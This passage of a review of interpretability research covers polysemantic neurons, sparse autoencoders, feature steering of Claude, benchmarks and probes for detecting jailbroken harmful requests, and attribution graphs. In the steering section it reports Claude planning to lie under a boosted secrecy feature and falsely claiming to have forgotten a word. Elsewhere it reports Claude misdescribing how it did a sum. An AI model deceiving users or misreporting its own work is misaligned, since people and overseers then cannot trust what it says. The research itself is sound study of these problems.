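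He qualifies these numbers at length. The share depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines, so counting them may turn one job into several. His tools can also make a neuron look messier than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it analysed only the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He removed the overall score from the essay at one point, but restored it because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

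He attributes most of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it responds to during training, each extension building on the last. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron would respond to several things *because* they are unrelated and rarely occur together.

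Recursive generalization is hard to test because a long enough chain can connect almost anything. One example is a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to dogs in flower fields and to broccoli. If an investigator may add links until the chain is complete, no neuron will count as an arbitrary mixture. The order of events could make the idea testable, because it predicts that the intermediate stages appear during training before the distant ones. Cammarata says this holds everywhere he has looked. A convincing test would have someone else choose the neurons, and would compare the chains with ones that investigators construct for random pairs of concepts.

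According to the summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), sparse autoencoders mostly recovered copies of neurons the network already had. 高 adds that the extracted features responded to several times as wide a range of inputs as the original neurons. If this holds up, the autoencoders were doing much less untangling than researchers thought.

### Neurons in language models

Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to neurons before Cammarata did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), they reported that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

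Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would activate on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

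Random text is an easy comparison, like the photographs from opposite extremes in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. In a harder test, the descriptions had to predict a neuron's activation word by word. Replacing the neuron's real activations with these predictions recovered 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, though this figure applies only where the neuron was highly active. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word pieces, which is a demanding test of whether a description captures what activates a neuron most. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They also define a neuron's meaning by its role in circuits and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary, which makes it easier for a neuron to count as having one function.

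On 28 November an outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), tested the sparsity result on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. For each model, the group measured how many neurons it had to keep for each piece of text to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also excluded from its count one group of neurons that is active on all text. With that group included and all neurons ranked together, the same model needed 12% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire had kept.

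A network made of clean parts can still be too large to follow, because anyone tracing a computation has to deal with the number of neurons, not the percentage that are clean. This reply doesn't test whether 90% of neurons have one main job, but inneratom-ai plans to test that next.

The most independent support for Cammarata comes from a two-part study by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, carried out under a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that had done most to promote sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly examined what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. It is a textbook polysemantic neuron when judged by its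 inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had found, but those neurons generally represented something related to the fact, so being spread out doesn't by itself make a fact unreadable.

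In the second part, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks, with mixed results. Trained classifiers were better than neurons at detecting harmful text. But neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, which counts in their favour because they need neither labels nor a second network. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training.

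### What is left of superposition

Some of the evidence for superposition comes directly from language models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a few neurons, to study more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, the model has spread that feature across them. Early layers did this for many features, whereas middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as the kind of text in the input. The amount of superposition may therefore differ between layers, and a single percentage for a whole model would hide this.

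Superposition may also be more likely in some parts of a model than in others. Language models have a residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. All the information passed between layers has to fit into it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that trained models with little spare capacity probably do use something like superposition there, because the need for compression is greater. She expects the interference to be too disruptive in the neurons inside each layer, where the model computes. If she is right, Cammarata would be right about neurons without contradicting the toy models, and sparse autoencoders would still have a use on the residual stream.

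Shi and colleagues' warning that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition helps Cammarata's case. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that such neurons may also arise because a network represents a concept in a way that no single direction captures. But the distinction between polysemanticity and superposition also limits what Cammarata can show. Even if he can explain polysemantic neurons, the usual symptom of superposition, without it, features could still overlap in ways that examining neurons one at a time wouldn't reveal.

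Other researchers were even less enthusiastic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, quotes several replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

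Hilton's objection is compatible with most of Cammarata's data, because researchers can label nearly every neuron and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata is arguing against a result that made his reputation, but his employer has a commercial interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

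### How much the diagram mattered

Cammarata believes that the early examples "convinced much of the field, including me". Shone and Dunlap likewise cite *Zoom In* first among the papers behind the move away from neurons, but for the observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The cat-and-car neuron shows that without the circuit diagram.

The underlying ideas are also older. Arora and colleagues credit a 1986 work by Paul Smolensky with the point that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons. Tigges and colleagues cite papers from 2016 and 2018 on neurons with several meanings and networks with more concepts than neurons. The diagram added an apparent example of a network mixing up a clean signal, along with a name for the phenomenon and a possible explanation.

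The diagram's influence is hard to separate from that of the people who drew it. Olah wrote most of *Zoom In*, had already presented its ideas in a 2019 keynote talk, and was the contact author for *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. The diagram may have persuaded him and his colleagues, or it may have illustrated what they already believed. Either way, a small group could take the idea from one laboratory to another even if the diagram convinced few outsiders.

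By 2023 the case for sparse autoencoders no longer depended on the diagram. Researchers had a mathematical account of how superposition could arise, and language models whose neurons they mostly could not label. They would probably have tried to extract features even without the car example in *Zoom In*. The diagram most likely mattered between 2020 and 2022, when it helped to make superposition the leading explanation before anyone had tested it properly. If Cammarata is right about language models as well, the more serious mistake was to trust the low neuron scores of 2023, because they made it seem necessary to train a second network before studying the first.

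## The Golden Gate Bridge chatbot and tests of steering

Anthropic's early results with sparse autoencoders came from a single-layer language model, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They recorded activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

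A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a fixed offset. If every direction has length 1, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + 5(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second is a penalty that grows with the features' total activity. Suppose the activations are (3, 4). Two features along the axes could rebuild them exactly with activities of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. One feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) could do the same with an activity of 5, which gives a lower penalty. Training therefore tends to give a combination its own feature if the combination is common enough to justify a place on the list of features.

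The researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working features.

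### Checking the bridge feature

To find features for the bridge, the researchers gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at which features were most active on the last word. The top one seemed specific to the bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The feature that later became famous was one of several that are active when Claude processes text about the bridge.

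Templeton and colleagues then had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 texts that activated the feature matched its label. Texts that activated it strongly all matched well. Weaker activations also came from texts about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. When the researchers tried the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in other languages, this feature had the highest average activation each time. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

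To find out whether the feature affected Claude's replies, they clamped it, which means holding its activity at a chosen value. If the feature's current activity is f and the chosen value is c, the activations change from x to

x + (c − f)d

Everything else stays the same, including the part of x that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. In the bridge experiment, c was ten times the highest activity the researchers had seen for the feature. If that maximum were 8, they would add 80 times the bridge direction on a word where the feature was inactive, and 72 times on a word where it was at its maximum. When they did this at every word, including the user's, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

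These are good checks, but they cover a feature that the researchers picked for its simple meaning. They also give little evidence of how often the feature fails to activate on text about the bridge, which was harder to measure. For a fairer sample, the researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and Claude 3 Opus explained the features significantly better. In another random sample, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. This result fits poorly with Cammarata's later conclusion that sparse autoencoders mostly recovered copies of existing neurons, although he studied different models.

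### Twenty-four hours online

The paper came out on 21 May 2024. Later that week, Anthropic put the altered model on its website, where visitors could reach it by clicking a Golden Gate logo. Anthropic's announcement said that if a visitor asked how to spend $10, the chatbot would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Visitors could use only the bridge feature, at a strength Anthropic had fixed, but readers of the paper could look up other features and the texts that activated them.

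"A precise, surgical change" fairly describes where Anthropic intervened, since it altered the activity of one feature. But the change made in the paper was very large compared with the model's normal activity. The researchers noted that they usually had to push features beyond their natural range to get interesting results, and that pushing them to around 100 times the maximum made the model repeat itself endlessly. "Surgical" also suggests little damage elsewhere, which neither the paper nor the announcement had measured.

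The two publications differed more on safety. The announcement only mentioned that Anthropic could alter safety-related features, while the paper described experiments. Turning up a feature for insecure code made Claude write a program with a security hole, and turning up one for secrecy made it plan to lie to the user. Turning up a feature for inner conflict made Claude more honest. When a user told Claude to forget a word, it normally claimed to have done so. With this feature at twice its maximum, it revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

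However, Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to "read too much into the mere existence of such features". A model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies, and these models were trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots. The researchers added that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. The announcement, written for a much larger audience, linked to the paper but left out this warning.

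### Ten predictions and a charge of safety washing

Stephen Casper, who had written a series of posts on whether interpretability was useful to engineers, had published ten predictions about the paper on 5 May. He gave a 99% chance that people would look at the texts that activated features and find them coherent, a 95% chance that the researchers would pick some interpretable features and turn them up or down, and an 80% chance that there would be a cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful kind of task.

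The other seven were harder, and most of them required the method to compete with existing tools. Casper gave the method a 25% chance of finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the autoencoder's training data, a 20% chance of beating a standard fine-tuning method, and only a 5% chance of carrying out a list of edits that nobody had chosen to suit it. The full list appears in Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a prediction market created by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

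By Casper's own assessment in *EIS XIII* (2024), the first three came true and the other seven did not. He gave the paper a score of −0.74. For each prediction with probability p, his rule awards 1 − p if it comes true and subtracts p if it doesn't, so the total is simply the number that came true minus the number he expected:

3 − (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74

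This shortfall is small, because if the predictions were independent, Casper's own probabilities implied about a one in three chance that all seven of the harder ones would fail. His better argument was that the paper contained chosen examples and almost no comparisons with other methods. He began to suspect that "safety washing", or using the language of safety to win credit in the media and government, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. As evidence, he pointed to sweeping claims in the paper, many promotional posts by employees, and a venture capital firm's claim to lawmakers that researchers had solved the black-box problem.

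Neel Nanda and others replied that the firm was responsible for its own false claim, since Anthropic's researchers had said publicly that much remained to be done. Casper agreed that this was basically fair, but thought researchers should write defensively when others are likely to misuse their words. Another commenter defended the paper's priorities, arguing that outsiders could run many of the missing tests but could not train autoencoders on a model of this size. Others agreed with Casper that people were overrating the work. One had looked through the examples for a feature about AI risk and found texts directly about that subject among the weakest activations. A safety monitor that raised an alarm only when the feature's activation passed some threshold would miss those texts.

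When asked whether steering was not already a practical task, Casper said that the researchers had chosen the edits after seeing which features they had. He wanted them to start from a list of edits that somebody else had chosen and compare the results with other ways of changing a model. An appendix to the paper included one small comparison. The researchers took seven cases in which features had worked and tried to get the same effect with a direction calculated from one or two pairs of example texts. This simpler method worked equally well in two cases and failed in five. But the test favoured features because it used only cases in which they had already succeeded, and the researchers said that the simpler method might do as well if it had more examples.

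The criticism that comparisons were missing was correct. The accusation about motives is hard to test, because the same choices would also make sense for a team doing early basic research. A paper written purely for credit would probably have contained fewer warnings.

In Mowshowitz's market, 18 traders bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved "no" on 2 June 2025. The test was demanding, because researchers could have achieved up to four of the seven harder items without changing the result.

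### Side effects

Five months after the chatbot, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured what steering did to the rest of the model, using 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and gave the model two tests of general and medical knowledge, along with questions designed to reveal social biases or political leanings.

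The model kept most of its abilities when the researchers steered any of the 29 features at settings between −5 and 5. Outside that range its accuracy fell sharply, sometimes so far that the model became unusable. The study refers readers to the May paper for details of the method. If the units are the same, the bridge experiment's setting of 10 was well outside the −5 to 5 range.

Even within this range, steering had effects that the labels did not predict. Raising a feature called "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. The feature's name describes the texts that activate it, which are discussions of gender bias, rather than the effect of turning it up. Similarly, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 4%.

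This could happen because the directions overlap, as in the example of the bridge and the fog, or because the model has learned that people who hold one view often hold the other. In the second case, the feature would be working properly and the model would be inferring one view from the other. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Turning up a feature for "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced scores for all nine kinds of bias in one test without lowering accuracy. At a strength of 5, the age-bias score fell by 17%. But when Anthropic compared steering with written instructions, in a limited experiment on abortion and immigration, the instructions produced intended effects and side effects similar in size to those of steering. The study covered 29 features out of millions, with only ten sampled answers per question. Anthropic concluded that steering, earlier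 described as "precise, surgical", might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the large comparison that Casper had asked for. They used two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for which Google had already released sparse autoencoders. At each of two layers in each model, they sampled 500 concepts from the published feature labels, which a language model had written.

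The rival methods learned each concept from 144 short texts, half of which expressed it. The simplest, the difference in means, subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. If the averages are (4, 1) for texts about the bridge and (1, 1) for other texts, the bridge direction is (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0). An autoencoder, by contrast, needs a long and expensive training run. Wu and colleagues also tested fine-tuning and prompting. For prompting, another model wrote an instruction for Gemma to bring in the concept.

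For the steering test, each method had to work the concept into answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets

3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

but a zero on any part makes the overall score zero. This rule would be harsh on Golden Gate Claude, because a fluent answer that is all about the bridge and ignores the question scores nothing.

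In the detection test, each method had to recognise texts that contained the concept. Its score is the chance that it rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Method | Steering (out of 2) | Detection (out of 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
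| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the training texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was clearly the best method for steering. At detection, the labelled features did worse than even a classifier that only counted words, which scored 0.914. However, the features steered better than several other simple methods, including linear probes, so the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is true of only some baselines. The researchers themselves developed ReFT-r1, which did best among the methods that add a direction to activations.

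The main doubt about the result is whether the features were labelled accurately. If a feature labelled "bridges" really responds to fog, turning it up will produce fog, and it will fail the test because its label is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels were often shallow and that this explained at least part of the poor performance. When they used the training texts to choose a better feature for each concept, detection improved a great deal but steering did not.

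### A reply with different labels

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark returned to the question. They also used Gemma-2-9B and Google's autoencoders, but changed how they labelled and selected the features.

Jørgensen and Hansen used labels written by people, the topic tags (such as "baseball") that users add to their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post on which the feature was active, and measured how well this predicted each tag. They threw out rare tags, as well as features with little direct influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, which they describe as a departure from AxBench. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each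 concept too, so this probably explains little of the difference.

In the original test, autoencoder features had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on this model, while AxBench's LoRA baseline had reached roughly 0.6. For several Stack Exchange forums, the features now scored about as well as that baseline. Prompting still did better than the features.

Part of the improvement came from selecting better features, which beat random ones even when both groups kept their old labels. A more lenient judge does not explain the new scores, because a hundred random features with their old labels scored about as badly as they had in AxBench. Another part of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, because prompting scores rose as well. Steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept score but still trailed in fluency and following the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form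 of "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

The two papers are compatible because they test different things. AxBench shows that looking up a concept by its published label and turning up that feature usually works badly. Jørgensen and Hansen show that an autoencoder contains some features that steer well, and that labelled data can help to find them. Their result supports the idea that features affect the model in ways people can understand. It is less useful to someone whose concept isn't among the 50 best matches, and relying on labelled data gives up one of the advantages of autoencoders, which was that they didn't need any.

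### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a use with more obvious value for safety. They tried to detect harmful requests from users, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying.

They expected autoencoders to help on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in a layer, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should pick up fewer such patterns.

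The researchers trained probes on 4,046 examples, including harmful requests with jailbreaks attached and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The main test used 3,850 examples from other collections. Their jailbreaks and their ways of making harmless requests look harmful did not appear in the training data.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, on the same scale as AxBench's detection test. Probes that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes that used larger groups of features, up to 50, did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of example but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

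To test whether the autoencoder was losing information, the researchers also trained ordinary probes on the reconstructed activations x̂ instead of the originals. The score fell by only 0.002 on familiar examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost information that helps probes generalize to new data.

The features were useful for checking the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers corrected this flaw before running the comparison. The correction also helped the ordinary probe, so the final scores understate what the features contributed. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. They also found no consistent advantage for autoencoders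 across many probing tasks, even in difficult conditions, as they explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*.

Smith and colleagues noted that even a perfect autoencoder might lose on this task, because "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. They found the result disheartening but not decisive, and moved away from the method because of the pattern across several studies. Those studies were not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. But Smith's group had little reason to want a negative result. It had trained and released the autoencoders itself, and agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's enthusiasm and his mentoring of young researchers.

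### Existence, reliability and usefulness

Claude 3 Sonnet almost certainly had a direction that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its replies, but it is less certain that the model itself used this direction as a unit of thought. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest of Anthropic's three autoencoders became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. The model was the same each time, so the boundaries between features depend partly on how many features the researchers set the autoencoder to learn.

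The Golden Gate Bridge feature was a poor guide to how other features behave. Anthropic's follow-up and AxBench both found that published labels often fail to predict what a feature does. The list of known features also has large gaps. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that finding every feature would take more computing power than it took to train Claude. Steering can be fairly dependable when researchers select the features and test each one, but a user who chooses a feature by its label alone can't expect the same reliability.

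Steering with features has not worked better than prompting, or telling the model what to do. The two roughly tied in Anthropic's small experiment, and prompting worked better in both papers that used AxBench. For detecting concepts, linear probes were more accurate than autoencoders and used much less compute. But all these tests specified the concept in advance, and most gave the competing methods labelled examples of it. None of the benchmarks measured how well autoencoders find things that nobody thought to look for, like the question marks in DeepMind's data, which should be their main advantage.

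## Diagrams and readouts of a language model's reasoning

Steering can show that a feature affects a model's output, but not how the model reaches an answer without steering. In March 2025 Anthropic published diagrams meant to show this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model, planned rhymes, added numbers and answered questions that take two steps of reasoning.

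### Building an attribution graph

The researchers considered the model's own neurons too hard to interpret, so they trained a "replacement model" that swaps the neurons for features from a transcoder. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons. Each of this transcoder's 30 million features could take input from one layer and contribute to all later ones, which shortens the chains a reader has to follow.

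The replacement model makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected it separately for each prompt. They copied Claude's attention patterns, which control how much each word draws on each earlier word. Where the features predicted a layer's output wrongly, they added an error term equal to the difference. The corrected version gives the same output as Claude on that prompt, but the output depends partly on error terms that nobody can interpret.

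With the attention patterns fixed, features influence one another by multiplication and addition. If feature A has an activity of 2 and the weight from A to feature B is 0.5, A contributes 1 to B's input. If another feature contributes −0.3 and an error term contributes 0.4, B's total input is 1.1, and more than a third of it comes from the error term, which is unexplained. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an arrow.

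A complete graph is far too large to read, so a program removes the features and arrows that have little influence on the output. Researchers then group similar features by hand and name the groups. The diagrams Anthropic published show the graph after both steps.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known diagram shows Claude completing a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The diagram showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to start the line without a plan and look for a rhyme only at the end, as a model that produces one word at a time could do.

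A graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the right answer through different steps from the original model. The researchers therefore tested the plan in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green".

Another graph showed Claude adding 36 and 59 along two paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When someone asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, as schools teach. That account was wrong, which is a good example of why researchers want to look at activations.

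The researchers estimated that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples were successes, and even in those the diagrams covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, a graph can show information moving from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word. The intervention on the rhyme is good evidence that Claude planned that couplet, but readers would have much less reason to trust a graph for another prompt without an intervention.

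Later researchers studied rhyming with other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same couplet to the larger Claude Opus 4.6 and again found signs of "rabbit" at the line break. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a couplet in which Claude rhymed "night" with "fight". When they replaced the planned word with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed to suit it, which is stronger evidence of planning than a new last word alone.

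Neel Nanda (2026) reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that he tried and failed to reproduce the J-lens poetry result on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He thought an error by his team or the model's weaker abilities might explain the failure. All three studies tested the conclusion about rhymes rather than the graphs, so they do not improve on the estimate of a quarter.

### How the J-lens works

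Researchers have to run a new analysis for every prompt to make an attribution graph, but they only have to compute the J-lens once per model. That calculation is long, but afterward reading any activation takes a single matrix multiplication.

To find which words an activation disposes a model to say, now or later, Gurnee and colleagues started from the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. It lists how much each number in the model's last layer would move if each number in an earlier layer rose slightly. For each layer l they calculated

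Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the list of activations at layer l and position t in the text, and h(final, t′) is the list in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average covers many such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h, they calculated

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗh))

W is the table the model itself uses to turn its last layer's output into a score for every word or piece of a word. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout lists the highest-scoring words.

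Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. Suppose a layer has only two numbers. In one text, the score for "soccer" rises by 2 for each unit added to the first number and by 3 for each unit added to the second. In another text, the rates are 2 and −3. The average rates are 2 and 0, so the averaged lens uses the first number, which raises the score in both texts, and ignores the second. For an activation of (1, 4), the averaged lens gives "soccer" a score of 2, whereas the rates from the first text alone would give 14. The lens can therefore miss a concept whose effect on the output varies greatly with context.

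The paper defines the J-space as the activations that can be built from a few J-lens patterns, usually up to 25 at once. By this measure, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations.

### Swapping unspoken words

To change Claude's silent choice from soccer to rugby, the researchers measured how strongly the soccer and rugby patterns were present and swapped the two amounts. If an activation had only three numbers, and the first two were the strengths of the soccer and rugby patterns, (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7). Real patterns overlap, and the calculation accounts for overlap between the two swapped patterns but not for their overlap with others.

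The researchers repeated the swap in 14 categories, including countries, animals and languages, with targets outside the model's ten most likely answers. As a stricter control, they made a separate representation of each concept from Claude's activations when it was about to talk about that concept, and split this into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, which contained about 93% of the variation. After they adjusted both parts to the same strength, swapping the J-space part put the target among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

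A small part of the representation controls what Claude reports, but this is partly true by construction, because the researchers defined J-lens patterns by their tendency to make the model say words. Experiments in which Claude uses a word without saying it are a better test of whether the lens reveals reasoning.

In one example, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, this kind of swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

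The spider pattern might contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and compared the depths at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a difference of about 17% of the model's depth, so Claude seems to have used "spider" before it computed "8". Nanda accepted this argument for Claude. In his tests on Qwen, however, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, perhaps because his questions were too easy.

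Anthropic's public summary featured another swap, from France to China. The same change made Claude give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and yuan as the currency. The paper reports that such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%) across countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 trials at double strength. They worked best for countries, the category the public example came from, and poorly for number words.

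### Silent arithmetic

The researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", they read the J-lens at successive layers. It showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it switched to the letters Claude was about to write. The copied sentence contained nothing about the calculation.

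When the prompt contained no such instruction, the answers almost never appeared in the readout. But when the prompt mentioned the target without asking Claude to think about it, the target appeared on most trials, nearly as often as when Claude was told to concentrate on it. Telling Claude not to think about the target made little difference, while describing it as irrelevant to the task made it appear less often. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unspoken content shows up in the readout, but weaker evidence that Claude puts it there on request.

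A longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, gave clearer evidence that the model worked in steps. In Opus 4.5, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the readout in the right order, followed by the answer, 49. Interventions at the same layers confirmed that the model was using those values there. Nanda found this especially convincing because a separate method of finding the numbers, which used differences between average activations, identified the same layers. He tried to reproduce the arithmetic results in Qwen but failed.

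Much of what Claude does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced the J-lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude processed a question about a Spanish passage, it called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens patterns at every word, except those for words Claude was about to say. Its multiple-choice answers and judgements of sentiment hardly changed, but at the strongest setting it failed almost all questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

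### Simpler lenses and later repairs

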